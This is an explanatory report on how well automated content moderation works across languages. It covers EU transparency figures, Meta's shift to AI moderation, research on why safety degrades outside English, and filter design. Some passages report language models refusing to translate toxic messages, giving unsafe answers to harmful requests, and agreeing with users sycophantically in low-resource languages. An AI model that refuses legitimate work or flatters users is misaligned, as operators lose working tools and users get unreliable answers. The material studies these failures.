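The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Article 42(2)(c) requires a breakdown by each of the 24 official languages of the member states (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). Turkish, Korean and the ten languages in UbuntuGuard are not among them, so the law doesn't require figures for messages in those languages, even when people in the EU write them.

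Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives an "automation overturn rate" for each language, meaning the share of automated actions on content that Facebook later reversed. These are some of the rates for January to June 2025:

| Language | Automation overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
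| Hungarian | 14.3% |
| Finnish | 13.3% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

English ranks in the middle, with 12 languages below it and 11 above. Languages rich in suffixes don't obviously do worse either. Hungarian and Finnish rank above English, though Estonian is well below it.

Overturn rates do not show that Facebook's filters work better in Slovenian than in English. Meta warns that some restored posts had been removed correctly and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored. Suppose 20% of automated removals are wrong in each of two languages. If Facebook restores half of the wrongly removed posts in one language and a quarter in the other, the overturn rates will be 10% and 5%. The lower rate would come from Facebook correcting fewer of its errors, perhaps because fewer people complain, rather than from a better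 filter. Across the EU, Facebook received about one complaint for every 11 posts and other items it removed, and restored roughly a third of the items people complained about.

The overturn rate also leaves out abuse the filters missed. A filter that removed only the most blatant abuse in Slovenian could have a low overturn rate while leaving most abuse online.

Even Meta's own figures are hard to reconcile. The report's overall rate, 4.1%, is lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages. The overall rate covers both Facebook and Instagram, and probably includes other kinds of automated action that people seldom get reversed, while the language table covers only unpaid content on Facebook.

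The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates for reports covering July 2025 onward. Platforms now have to give accuracy, precision and recall, both overall and by language. Trujillo and colleagues checked the first reports, for July to December 2025, from eight social platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, X for 7, and LinkedIn for 22, though the paper elsewhere describes LinkedIn's figures as being by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

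Figures reported by country can't show how filter performance differs between languages, because posts from Germany include Turkish, Arabic and English as well as German, and posts in German also come from Austria. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content.

The overall figures suggest that the platforms still aren't measuring the same thing:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
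|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook can report an accuracy of 100% and still miss nearly half of all violations, because accuracy also counts every acceptable post the filter leaves alone. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, missing 48% of violations reduces accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points, too little to show after rounding.

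Recall is more informative, but a platform can estimate it only by looking for violations that its filter missed. A platform that reviews a random sample of all its posts will find more missed violations than one that counts only the posts users report, so its recall will look worse. Taken literally, YouTube's figure means that automated moderation missed 998 of every 1,000 violations, while X's means that it missed about 13. A difference that large probably comes from how the two companies count. Until platforms publish comparable definitions, readers can't compare their by-language tables.

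### The dispute at Meta

Meta is replacing much of its human moderation with language models. They had taken over about half of human review requests, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, an August 2026 account of a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. In March the company had said that its new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, according to Business Today (2026). That figure does not measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

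*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises complaints from Meta employees that the Guardian reported on 25 November 2026. Employees said that Meta's AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said that some moderation teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff, and that it has become harder for users to get mistakes corrected.

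Meta rejected the description of its moderation as dysfunctional. It said that in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "on average" when acting against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. Meta did not break these figures down by language.

Without a breakdown by language, Meta's figures don't contradict its employees' accounts. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and 90% of decisions concern major languages, where AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people. Even if AI made 50% more mistakes than people in the remaining languages, it would still make 13% fewer overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). The employees' accounts fit this kind of pattern but don't include error counts, so they can't establish it.

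The accuracy reports required by EU law don't settle the matter either, because they cover only the EU's official languages and Facebook's overturn rates don't compare AI with human moderators.

Any comparison between filters and human moderators also depends on whether the moderators read posts in the original language. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* found that English-speaking reviewers who read translated posts judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers. If Meta's human moderators worked from translations in some languages, a filter could outperform them in those languages without performing well.

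## Why does performance differ between languages?

Researchers usually offer four explanations. Most languages have few labelled examples for training filters, developers translate much of the training data from English, tokenisers split text into many more pieces in some languages than in others, and some references and taboos lose their force in another culture. There is good evidence that all four problems exist, but much less about how many of a filter's mistakes each one causes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) is the best attempt so far to separate the causes, but it measures how often chatbots refuse harmful requests, not how well filters detect them.

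### Few labelled examples

A classifier can't easily learn to recognise a kind of harm that is missing from its training examples. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, looked for six kinds of harm in safety datasets for French, Swahili and Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger. They found untranslated text for four kinds in French, four in Swahili and two in Hausa. They found no Hausa data on self-harm, even in translation. People often mention self-harm indirectly, so a filter especially needs examples of how they do so in each language.

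There is less data available than the number of datasets suggests. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, and only 300 of the 986 prompts described for one Hausa dataset had been released. Larger datasets are also not always better. AfriHate, a collection of labelled tweets in African languages, has three times as many tweets in Swahili as in Hausa, but its annotators agreed less about the Swahili ones (0.55, compared with 0.75 for Hausa, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

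These counts don't show how much a filter would improve with more data. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that language models do better at general tasks in African languages with more text, and attributes this to the languages' share of the training data. That is plausible, but languages with more text also tend to have more labelled examples and better translation software, so the correlation can't show which of these helps.

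### Training data translated from English

Developers often use translations to fill gaps in training data. *CREST* (2025) describes a safety classifier for 100 languages. Its developers translated the training data into only 13 widely used languages and relied on similarities between languages to cover the rest. Most of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training samples are also machine translations, and none are in Hausa or Swahili.

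Translation can change a message's meaning while its label stays the same. In MultiJail, the prompt set the Stanford team used, one English question is about selling drugs to children, but its Bengali translation is about selling them medicine. A classifier trained on the Bengali version with the label "unsafe" would learn to flag a question that a pharmacist might ask.

*CultureGuard* (2025) describes a check for this problem. Its developers adapted English examples to each culture, translated them with Google Translate and then back into English, and kept only those whose safety label had not changed. The check should catch the medicine question, which would come back in English as a harmless one. It would miss a wrong word that the software turns back into the right one, and it can't show whether a native speaker would write such a message.

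The same procedure can work better in one language than in another. In UbuntuGuard, the translated rules had an average quality score of 93 out of 100 in Swahili but 66 in Hausa.

The most useful experiment would train the same filter once on translated messages and once on native ones, then test both versions on real messages. The available evidence is less direct. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that harms with several elements often change meaning in translation and that safety systems then miss them. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models had similar internal representations of literal translations and culturally adapted versions of prompts, but neither was closely connected to what the models had learned from safety training in English. Adapting a translation to the culture may therefore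 not be enough to make English safety training carry over, though this evidence is only correlational.

### Languages cut into more pieces

A tokeniser's vocabulary consists largely of strings that were common in the text used to build it. English words therefore tend to stay whole, while words in other languages break into fragments. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

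The gap has since narrowed, but more for some languages than for others. The table shows how many tokens a text needs for each token in the English version, with an older and a newer OpenAI tokeniser. The Hindi and Marathi figures come from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), and the others from *Inherited Weights* (2026), which used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| Language | GPT-4's tokeniser | GPT-4o's tokeniser |
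|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1.47 | 1.15 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 |

The number of tokens a language needs depends partly on the tokeniser. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that Amharic, which has its own script, needs 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English with the newer OpenAI tokeniser, but only 2.5 times as many with Google's Gemma 4. Guard models inherit these differences from the models they are built on. According to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), an average word of Odia, an Indian language, takes about 17 tokens in Llama 3.1 and 14 in Qwen3, the model families on which Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are built.

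Counting tokens per word can mislead, especially for languages with many suffixes. One Zulu word may express what takes several words in English, so Somide's figure of 2.3 for Zulu overstates the extra tokens needed for a whole text. Yoruba has many short words, so Somide's figure of 1.9 probably understates the extra tokens. *Inherited Weights* gives 3.1 for Yoruba with the same tokeniser, though the two sources also used different texts.

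More training text would not remove all of the inequality between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes separate tokenisers for different languages, each trained in the same way on the same amount of data. The tokenisers still differed widely in how many tokens they used for the same content.

Extra tokens make a filter slower and more expensive, and less of a conversation fits into its input. They may also make its verdicts worse, but this is harder to establish. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy for ten models on five subjects. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose, and the relationship was statistically significant in 24. But the paper notes that tokenizers also tend to split languages with little training text into more tokens, so the lack of text may explain part of the result.

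Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between tokens per word and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. Swahili and Wolof both need about 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, but GPT-4o averaged 74% on tests in Swahili and 37% in Wolof. It averaged 59% in Amharic, even though Amharic needs many tokens per word. Somide's explanation is that GPT-4o was trained on far more Swahili and Amharic than Wolof. This fits the scores, but the study did not measure how much of each language was in the training data.

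Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) come closer to isolating the tokeniser's effect in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, where they kept the text the same and changed only how it was split into tokens. Across 27 languages, this lowered performance by an average of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. The losses were larger in languages whose text is normally split into more tokens. A misspelling also changes how a word is split, so disguises may lower performance more in those languages. This is a guess, because the experiment used neither disguised messages nor moderation tasks.

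### Separating the causes

The Stanford team borrowed a method from exam research, where a candidate's chance of answering correctly depends on both the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the candidate is a chatbot, the question is a harmful request, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

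- θ, the model's general tendency to respond safely
- δ, how far that tendency changes for this model in this language
- β, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- γ, the added difficulty of the language for all models
- τ, the added difficulty of this particular request in this language, once the other terms are accounted for
- α, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

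English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. Take α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −1.5, and suppose that another language has δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2. One request transfers badly into that language and has τ = 1.5:

| Case | Inside the brackets | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 − (−1.5) = 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Other language, typical request | 0.7 − (−1.3) = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Other language, badly transferred request | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.62 |

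Changing the language raises the share of unsafe responses from 8% to 12%, while the badly transferred request raises it to 38%. An average over hundreds of requests would hide such a case.

To estimate these terms, the team used MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages, including Korean, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, among them GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Most ran at four randomness settings, giving 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every request ten times. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million responses. On a sample of 300, its safe-or-unsafe judgments matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97%.

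The data alone can't determine every term, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in the same language would leave the predictions unchanged. The team therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages and assumed that their τ values were close to zero. They also used a statistical method that pulls the other τ values towards zero unless there is strong evidence against this.

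The results are stronger evidence that request-specific gaps exist than they are for any particular gap. Including τ, the term for these gaps, raised the model's AUC on held-out responses from 0.89 to 0.94. But when another language replaced English as the baseline, the lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared only a little over half their entries.

### What translation quality explains

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ (a correlation of about −0.10). Bad translations can still do a lot of harm, but they were too rare to explain much of the overall pattern. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. The average τ was 0.58 for these and 0.13 for good translations.

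The largest gaps came from a question about hot-wiring a car, which the Bengali translation turned into a question about warming one. Its τ was 8.2 in Bengali but also above 5 in six other languages, including Italian. Some of that may come from the English version, because τ measures the difference from English, and a request that models refuse unusually reliably in English will show a gap in every other language.

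Zhang and colleagues compared requests within each language, so the 1% does not measure how much of the whole language gap translation causes. If every Javanese translation were equally poor, the damage would appear in γ or δ, and translation quality would have no correlation with τ. This may be why a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski, which Onuoha and colleagues cite, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that translation quality was the main factor in the remaining differences between languages. The same limit applies to the Stanford finding that extra tokens had almost no correlation with τ.

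### References and taboos

To look for cultural causes, the team examined 30 of the requests that had very large gaps and perfect translations. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One of these requests was for an American politician's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Five of the 12 also came across differently, for instance as less threatening or less specific.

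That sample is small and has no comparison group. Many requests in a collection written in English mention American things, so mismatches might be nearly as common among requests with small gaps. Zhang and colleagues call cultural mismatch only a plausible contributor.

The effect could be larger for filters on social platforms. MultiJail consists largely of requests for help with something harmful, such as theft, and most places agree on what counts as theft. Whether a remark is an insult depends much more on local history and taboos. Translated tests also can't measure how filters handle insults that exist only in the other language, because no English sentence would translate into them.

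### When English is the least safe language

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model tend to behave alike, so counting models is more informative, and 6 of the 16 models showed the pattern. Across all its configurations, Grok responded unsafely to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. On XSafety, a separate set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations showed the same pattern, including eight GPT configurations.

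The models looked safe in Bengali, and for Grok this does not seem to be because it didn't understand the questions. GPT-4.1 mini checked Grok's responses for signs of incomprehension and found them in about 4% of responses in Javanese, 2% in Swahili and under 1% in Bengali. Without those responses, Grok's unsafe rate was 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali, still well below the 22.3% in English.

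This check rules out obvious confusion as the explanation for Grok, but not partial understanding, because a model that recognised the word for "bomb" and refused without following the rest of the sentence would count as having understood. The check didn't cover DeepSeek or Claude.

Excessive caution could also explain the difference. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about protecting a credit card from criminals, but the study counts refusing them as safe. A model that refuses more of everything in Bengali would therefore appear safer in Bengali. Testing this explanation would require a false positive rate for each language.

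Language models can be more or less cautious in other languages than in English. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about culture in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. The models refused less often than in English when the prompt gave them a local identity, and more often when it asked them to answer as an observer.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, favour replies that agree with the user. It gave each model two ready-written replies to a user's opinion and measured which one the model assigned a higher probability, so garbled output couldn't affect the result. The models preferred the agreeing reply 11 to 36 percentage points more often in languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which are almost absent from chatbot training, than in widely used ones. Incomprehension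 can't easily explain this, because a model that understood nothing and had no bias towards either reply would prefer the agreeing one about 50% of the time, and in the worst cases the rate exceeded 70%.

### What carries over to filters

The Stanford method would suit filters well. Researchers could replace "safe response" with "correct verdict" and estimate the terms separately for violating and acceptable messages. This would show whether a language lowers recall, raises false positives or both. The warnings about mistranslated test messages also apply to filters, since most multilingual filter tests contain translations.

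Chatbot refusal rates don't measure how well a filter would perform, because a chatbot can recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway, while a filter only has to recognise it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models' internal activity distinguished harmful from harmless requests in less-resourced languages, but that the models failed to refuse the harmful ones. The performance of a filter built on the same model might therefore drop less outside English than the chatbot's does.

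There is little reason to expect filters to share Grok's weakness in English. Zhang and colleagues can't explain this weakness, but suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both scored highest in English on their standard test.

### Why the number of speakers is a poor guide

Researchers have directly measured token counts, gaps in the data and the quality of particular translations. They have mostly inferred from correlations that scarce or translated training data makes filters less accurate, and the effect of culture is even less certain. None of these causes tracks the number of people who use a language online closely enough to support the rule that fewer speakers means less safety.

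A language's script matters as well as its number of speakers. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that languages with few speakers still needed relatively few tokens if they were written in Latin script, but many more if they were written in other scripts. Javanese has about as many native speakers as Italian, but in the Stanford study 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with at most 27% in Italian. These figures exclude the 40 requests used as a baseline and allow for each language's general difficulty.

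Performance also depends on which languages developers train a model for. In a test by Shah and colleagues, Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M agreed with users about as often in less-resourced languages as in widely used ones. They attribute this to training aimed at those less-resourced languages. Both models did much worse in languages that this training didn't cover.

How safely models respond in a language can also change quickly, even when its number of speakers barely changes. Onuoha and colleagues cite a test in which a chatbot from 2023 gave unsafe responses to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. By 2026, Marx and Dunaiski found that single translated requests had largely stopped working on newer models, although attacks spread over several turns still produced harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

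## How should a service filter messages in many languages?

A service should judge its filters by the language they handle worst, because an average can look good while one language has little protection. Suppose 90% of violations are in English, where the filter's recall is 95%, and 10% are in another language, where it is 60%. Overall recall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%, but anyone who can switch to the second language faces a filter with only 60% recall. If a third of the English violations moved there, overall recall would fall to 81% with no change to either filter.

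People who use only the second language are worse off even if nobody switches languages. Nearly half of the missed violations are in their language, though it accounts for a tenth of all violations. The average also encourages developers to work on English first, because raising recall by 2 points in English improves the average as much as raising it by 18 points in the other language, and is probably easier.

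*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports that some users posted in Quechua, a group of Indigenous South American languages, instead of Spanish because they found that Quechua was often unmoderated. The report draws on an 18-month study by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, of moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. Many users in the four language studies evaded filters because they considered the moderation unfair, but switching languages also works for abuse if the readers know both languages.

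### Layering the filters

OpenAI and Roblox both run lightweight filters first and save their largest models for messages that those filters flag or can't classify confidently. This saves computing, but it can miss many violations in languages where the first filters are less accurate. Suppose a small classifier catches 95% of violations in English and 65% in Tamil, and a language model then confirms 90% of the violations that reach it. The whole system catches 85.5% in English and 58.5% in Tamil. Even a perfect language model couldn't raise the Tamil figure above 65%, because the other violations would never reach it.

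An operator can send messages straight to the language model if they are in languages the small classifier handles poorly. If few messages are in these languages, the extra cost is modest. At $42 per million checks, the earlier estimate for a cheap model with a 1,000-token policy, checking half a million messages a day would cost $21 a day. But this helps only if the language model is better than the classifier in that language, which the operator has to test.

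A keyword list at the front of the system works best if it blocks only strings with no innocent use, such as known scam links. Other entries need a separate list for each language, because a word like *matar* means "to kill" in Spanish but "peas" in Hindi. When a Turkish entry also matches innocent words, the filter can send the message to the language model instead of blocking it. If every layer can block messages, their mistakes add up, so three layers that each wrongly block 1% of acceptable messages could together block nearly 3%.

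### Checking both the original and the normalised text

Normalisation recovers some disguised words but damages some ordinary ones. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages that CDT studied. Their paper, *Think Outside the Data*, reports that common ways of preparing text for a model were designed mainly for English and lead to critical errors in these languages, whose words have more complex forms. This is expert testimony rather than a measured error rate, but it fits the Turkish and Arabizi examples above, where lowercasing or replacing digits turned one word into another.

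Checking both the original and normalised versions of a message keeps information that normalisation would remove. But blocking a message when either version looks abusive can raise the number of false positives. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of acceptable messages in each version, it will wrongly flag between 2% and 4% overall, depending on how often it flags the same messages in both.

It is safer to treat a match that appears only after normalisation as a reason to check the message again. The operator can give a language model the original and normalised versions and let it decide whether *7abibi* is a disguise or an ordinary Arabic word. Guo and colleagues did something similar when they added pinyin to Chinese comments, which helped GPT-4o catch somewhat more of the offensive ones.

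### Translating first or judging the original

Many languages have no good toxicity classifier, so an operator may want to translate messages into English and use an English one. *Translate, then Detect*, a study by researchers at Meta and two European universities, tested this directly on moderation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) covers 17 languages, including Turkish, Tamil and Amharic, and uses only text that people wrote and labelled. The researchers combined four translation systems with publicly available classifiers, and also tried Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, as a moderator:

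| First method | Second method | First method did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Translate, then use an English classifier | Use an off-the-shelf classifier on the original | 13 of 16 languages |
| Translate, then use an English classifier | Use a classifier trained on the same kind of text | 3 of 7 languages |
| Translate, then ask Llama 3.1 8B | Ask Llama 3.1 8B about the original | 6 of 7 low-resource languages |
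| Translate, then use an English classifier | Translate, then ask Llama 3.1 8B | 6 of 7 low-resource languages |

Translation is therefore a good first choice for an operator with no labelled examples. If the operator has enough labelled examples of similar text to train a classifier, training one is more often the better choice.

The result of 13 out of 16 somewhat overstates the advantage of translation. For each language, the researchers compared the best combination of translator and classifier with the best classifier run on the original text, and translation had more options to choose from. When they used the same classifier for both methods, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the extra options can't explain much of the result.

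Translation helped most in languages with plenty of online text and good translation software. It therefore helps least in the languages where filtering most needs improvement, and translating every message could widen the gap in filtering quality between languages.

Some language models also refused to translate toxic messages. If the system treats a refusal as an empty, harmless message, the most blatant abuse may get through the filter. Further training on translation largely stopped refusals by Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample that people checked, the retrained model translated every message, including those the original had refused. Retraining improved detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more resources, but sometimes harmed it in the others.

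*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation errors carry over into the filter's verdict, and that meaning is especially likely to shift in dialects, mixed-language messages and languages with complex word forms. Translation can also add an insult that was not in the original or remove one that was. Deliberate disguise makes these problems worse. Translation software handles disguised Korean reviews like those in the KOTOX study poorly, so a filter given only the translation would have little usable information.

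Translating messages into English may help a small language model moderate them more than it helps a large one, though the evidence is indirect. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used software to translate harmless tasks into English and the chatbot's answers back into the original language. In less-resourced European languages, this made the answers of models with 8 billion parameters more fluent and correct, but it did little for models with 70 billion. Writing a good answer is a different task from recognising an insult, so a service would have to test whether translation improves its moderation.

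The same study measured how often chatbots gave harmful answers after safety training in different languages. In six less-resourced languages, including Slovenian and Latvian, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 9.06% of harmful requests after training in English alone and 0.77% after training in all 12 languages. The multilingual training used twelve times as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement. The smaller model's rate rose from 3.29% to 5.98%. Training guard models in more languages is also promising, but the results from Krasnodębska and colleagues give no reason to assume that it always works.

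If the budget allows, a service can judge both the original message and a translation. If the two verdicts differ, that is a good reason to ask someone who speaks the language. Matching verdicts can still be wrong, since the filter may miss the same cultural reference in both versions.

### One threshold or one per language

*Translate, then Detect* mostly reports AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks messages but not where to set the threshold. Suppose a classifier gives every message in one language half the score it would give the same message in English. Its ranking, and so its AUC, would be equally good in both languages. But a threshold of 0.7 would catch nothing in the other language, where no score can exceed 0.5. A separate threshold of 0.35 for that language would catch the same messages that 0.7 catches in English.

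Usually the ranking is worse as well, and then no threshold can remove the whole gap. Take these invented figures:

| Language and threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English, 0.7 | 90% | 2% |
| Second language, 0.7 | 60% | 0.5% |
| Second language, 0.5 | 75% | 2% |
| Second language, 0.3 | 90% | 9% |

If a service uses the same threshold for English and a second language, speakers of the second language get less protection from abuse but also have fewer messages wrongly blocked. The operator can equalise either the false positive rates or the recall, but needs a better model to equalise both. If it equalises recall, it will block acceptable messages in the second language 4.5 times as often as in English.

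Even if a filter has the same error rates in two languages, its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, will differ if violations are more common in one of them. A moderator who compares languages by precision might blame the filter for a difference caused by how often users break the rules.

Two thresholds per language avoid some of this conflict. The software blocks messages that score above the higher threshold and sends those between the two for a second look. In the example, the thresholds could be 0.3 and 0.5, and the higher one would give both languages the same rate of wrongful blocks.

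One drawback of separate thresholds is that each needs enough labelled messages to set it. With 200 acceptable messages, a measured false positive rate of 2% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. With 1,000 messages, the margin is about 0.9 points. Another drawback is that the software must recognise the language, which a user could exploit by adding a few words of another language to get a more lenient threshold. For mixed or unidentified text, the system can apply the threshold for each likely language and refer the message for review if the results differ.

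### Asking people who speak the language

Referring uncertain messages to people can take several moderators for a single language. Suppose 50,000 messages a day arrive in the second language and 1% break the rules. About 3,540 messages would fall between the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, and only 75 of them would be violations. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, so this queue would need four or five people, who would read about 46 acceptable messages for every violation they found. A language model could shorten the queue first, but moderators would not see any violations it dismissed.

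The moderators' pace also casts doubt on the quality of their decisions. Assuming seven hours of reviewing a day, a moderator who handles 700 to 1,000 items has 25 to 36 seconds for each. Many moderators had little psychological support, and some lost income if they fell behind. ECNL (2025), a report by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes human review as vital for understanding context but costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful.

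Hiring somebody who speaks the language may not be enough. Elswah and colleagues found that companies gave Tunisian moderators posts from the Gulf, whose dialect and customs they knew less well. Kenyans did most of the Kiswahili moderation, including for Tanzania. Quechua varieties differ greatly, and speakers often spell the same word differently. Some moderators in the Tamil study reviewed posts in machine translation without knowing the original language, so they were unlikely to suspect translation errors.

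JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, relies mainly on human moderators and assigns them content in their native language, with attention to each country's laws and customs. Elswah and colleagues found high user satisfaction, but the platform has only three million users, and it is unclear whether this approach would work for a service with billions.

If a rule doesn't fit the language, even a person or language model that applies it perfectly will leave some harmful posts up. Former Quechua moderators said that some harmful posts stayed up because the terms had no equivalent in the Spanish policy, so there was no clear violation to enforce. Tamil users reported that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because their American rules did not list caste among protected characteristics.

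Local rules can fix such gaps but may also restrict legitimate speech. TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a stimulant plant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. An Indian company banned criticism of the philosopher Periyar in Tamil but allowed it in other Indian languages. Rules that follow local norms may suppress speech about women's rights or LGBTQ people where a government or a majority disapproves of it. Moderators also forgot which version of a rule applied where. Software could reduce this problem by supplying the right rule with each message.

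If moderators review only uncertain cases, they miss the messages that a filter misclassifies with high confidence. A model that doesn't recognise an insult may give it a very low toxicity score, so moderators also need to see some of the messages the filter let through.

### Testing the system

A test of the whole system has to use text that native speakers wrote, because translated messages lack local insults, slang and spelling. Native speakers should also label the text. CDT's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) first recommends recruiting native annotators. Many researchers whom Elswah and colleagues met had already built datasets for their own dialects with help from students and friends, but felt that technology companies ignored them.

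Real messages are the best test material, but violations are rare. If 0.29% of messages are hateful, as in the Twitter sample described earlier, reviewers would have to read about 34,500 random messages to find 100 hateful ones. One person reading 700 a day would need 49 days. Even then, a measured recall of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Sampling by score is more efficient. Reviewers read a larger share of the messages with middling or high scores and a smaller share of those with low scores, then weight the results to match the actual traffic. Estimates for the low-scoring messages are still imprecise. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 from the 100,000 lowest-scoring messages and find two violations. The best estimate is 200 missed violations among the 100,000, but the true number could plausibly be from 25 to 720. User reports can help find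 more examples, but they can't replace the random sample because people report some kinds of abuse more than others.

A service should report test results separately for romanised and mixed-language messages. Ideally, the test should include the same messages in each script, as the Bangla test did, so that differences in recall can't come from one set of messages being easier. Some of the text should come from people who normally write this way, because conversion software spells words more consistently than people do.

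False-positive rates should also be checked for each group within a language. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 11% of acceptable messages in Moroccan Arabic but only 1% in other Arabic dialects. If a tenth of the acceptable messages are Moroccan, the average is 2%, which looks harmless. The test should therefore include ordinary messages in each major dialect, as well as messages containing reclaimed words, quotations or complaints about abuse, with labels from members of the communities concerned.

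For the adaptive part, native speakers can try to get violating messages past the filter, with the same feedback and account limits that real users have. Other speakers should then read the successful rewrites without seeing the originals and explain what the rewrites mean. The results should show how many messages got through within one, five and ten tries. An automated attacker can make more attempts, but one that writes poor Tamil will make the Tamil filter look stronger than it is.

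The service should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, the policy or the translation software, and publish recall and false positive rates for each language, along with the number of messages each rate is based on. EU law already requires some figures by language, but only for large platforms and official EU languages. Publishing a low recall could show abusers which languages to use, but withholding it gives little protection, since the people who switched to Quechua found the gap without it. The service can publish the rates without revealing which disguises worked.

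### Where companies and their critics disagree

Meta argues that language models can apply its rules more accurately and consistently to billions of items. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and it will put AI first only where AI has consistently beaten the existing systems in all tests. That condition is sensible where the existing system is good, but a model can beat a poor system and still moderate badly. One major social media company brought in moderators who spoke Indigenous languages only a few years ago, when it also began applying its global rules to Quechua.

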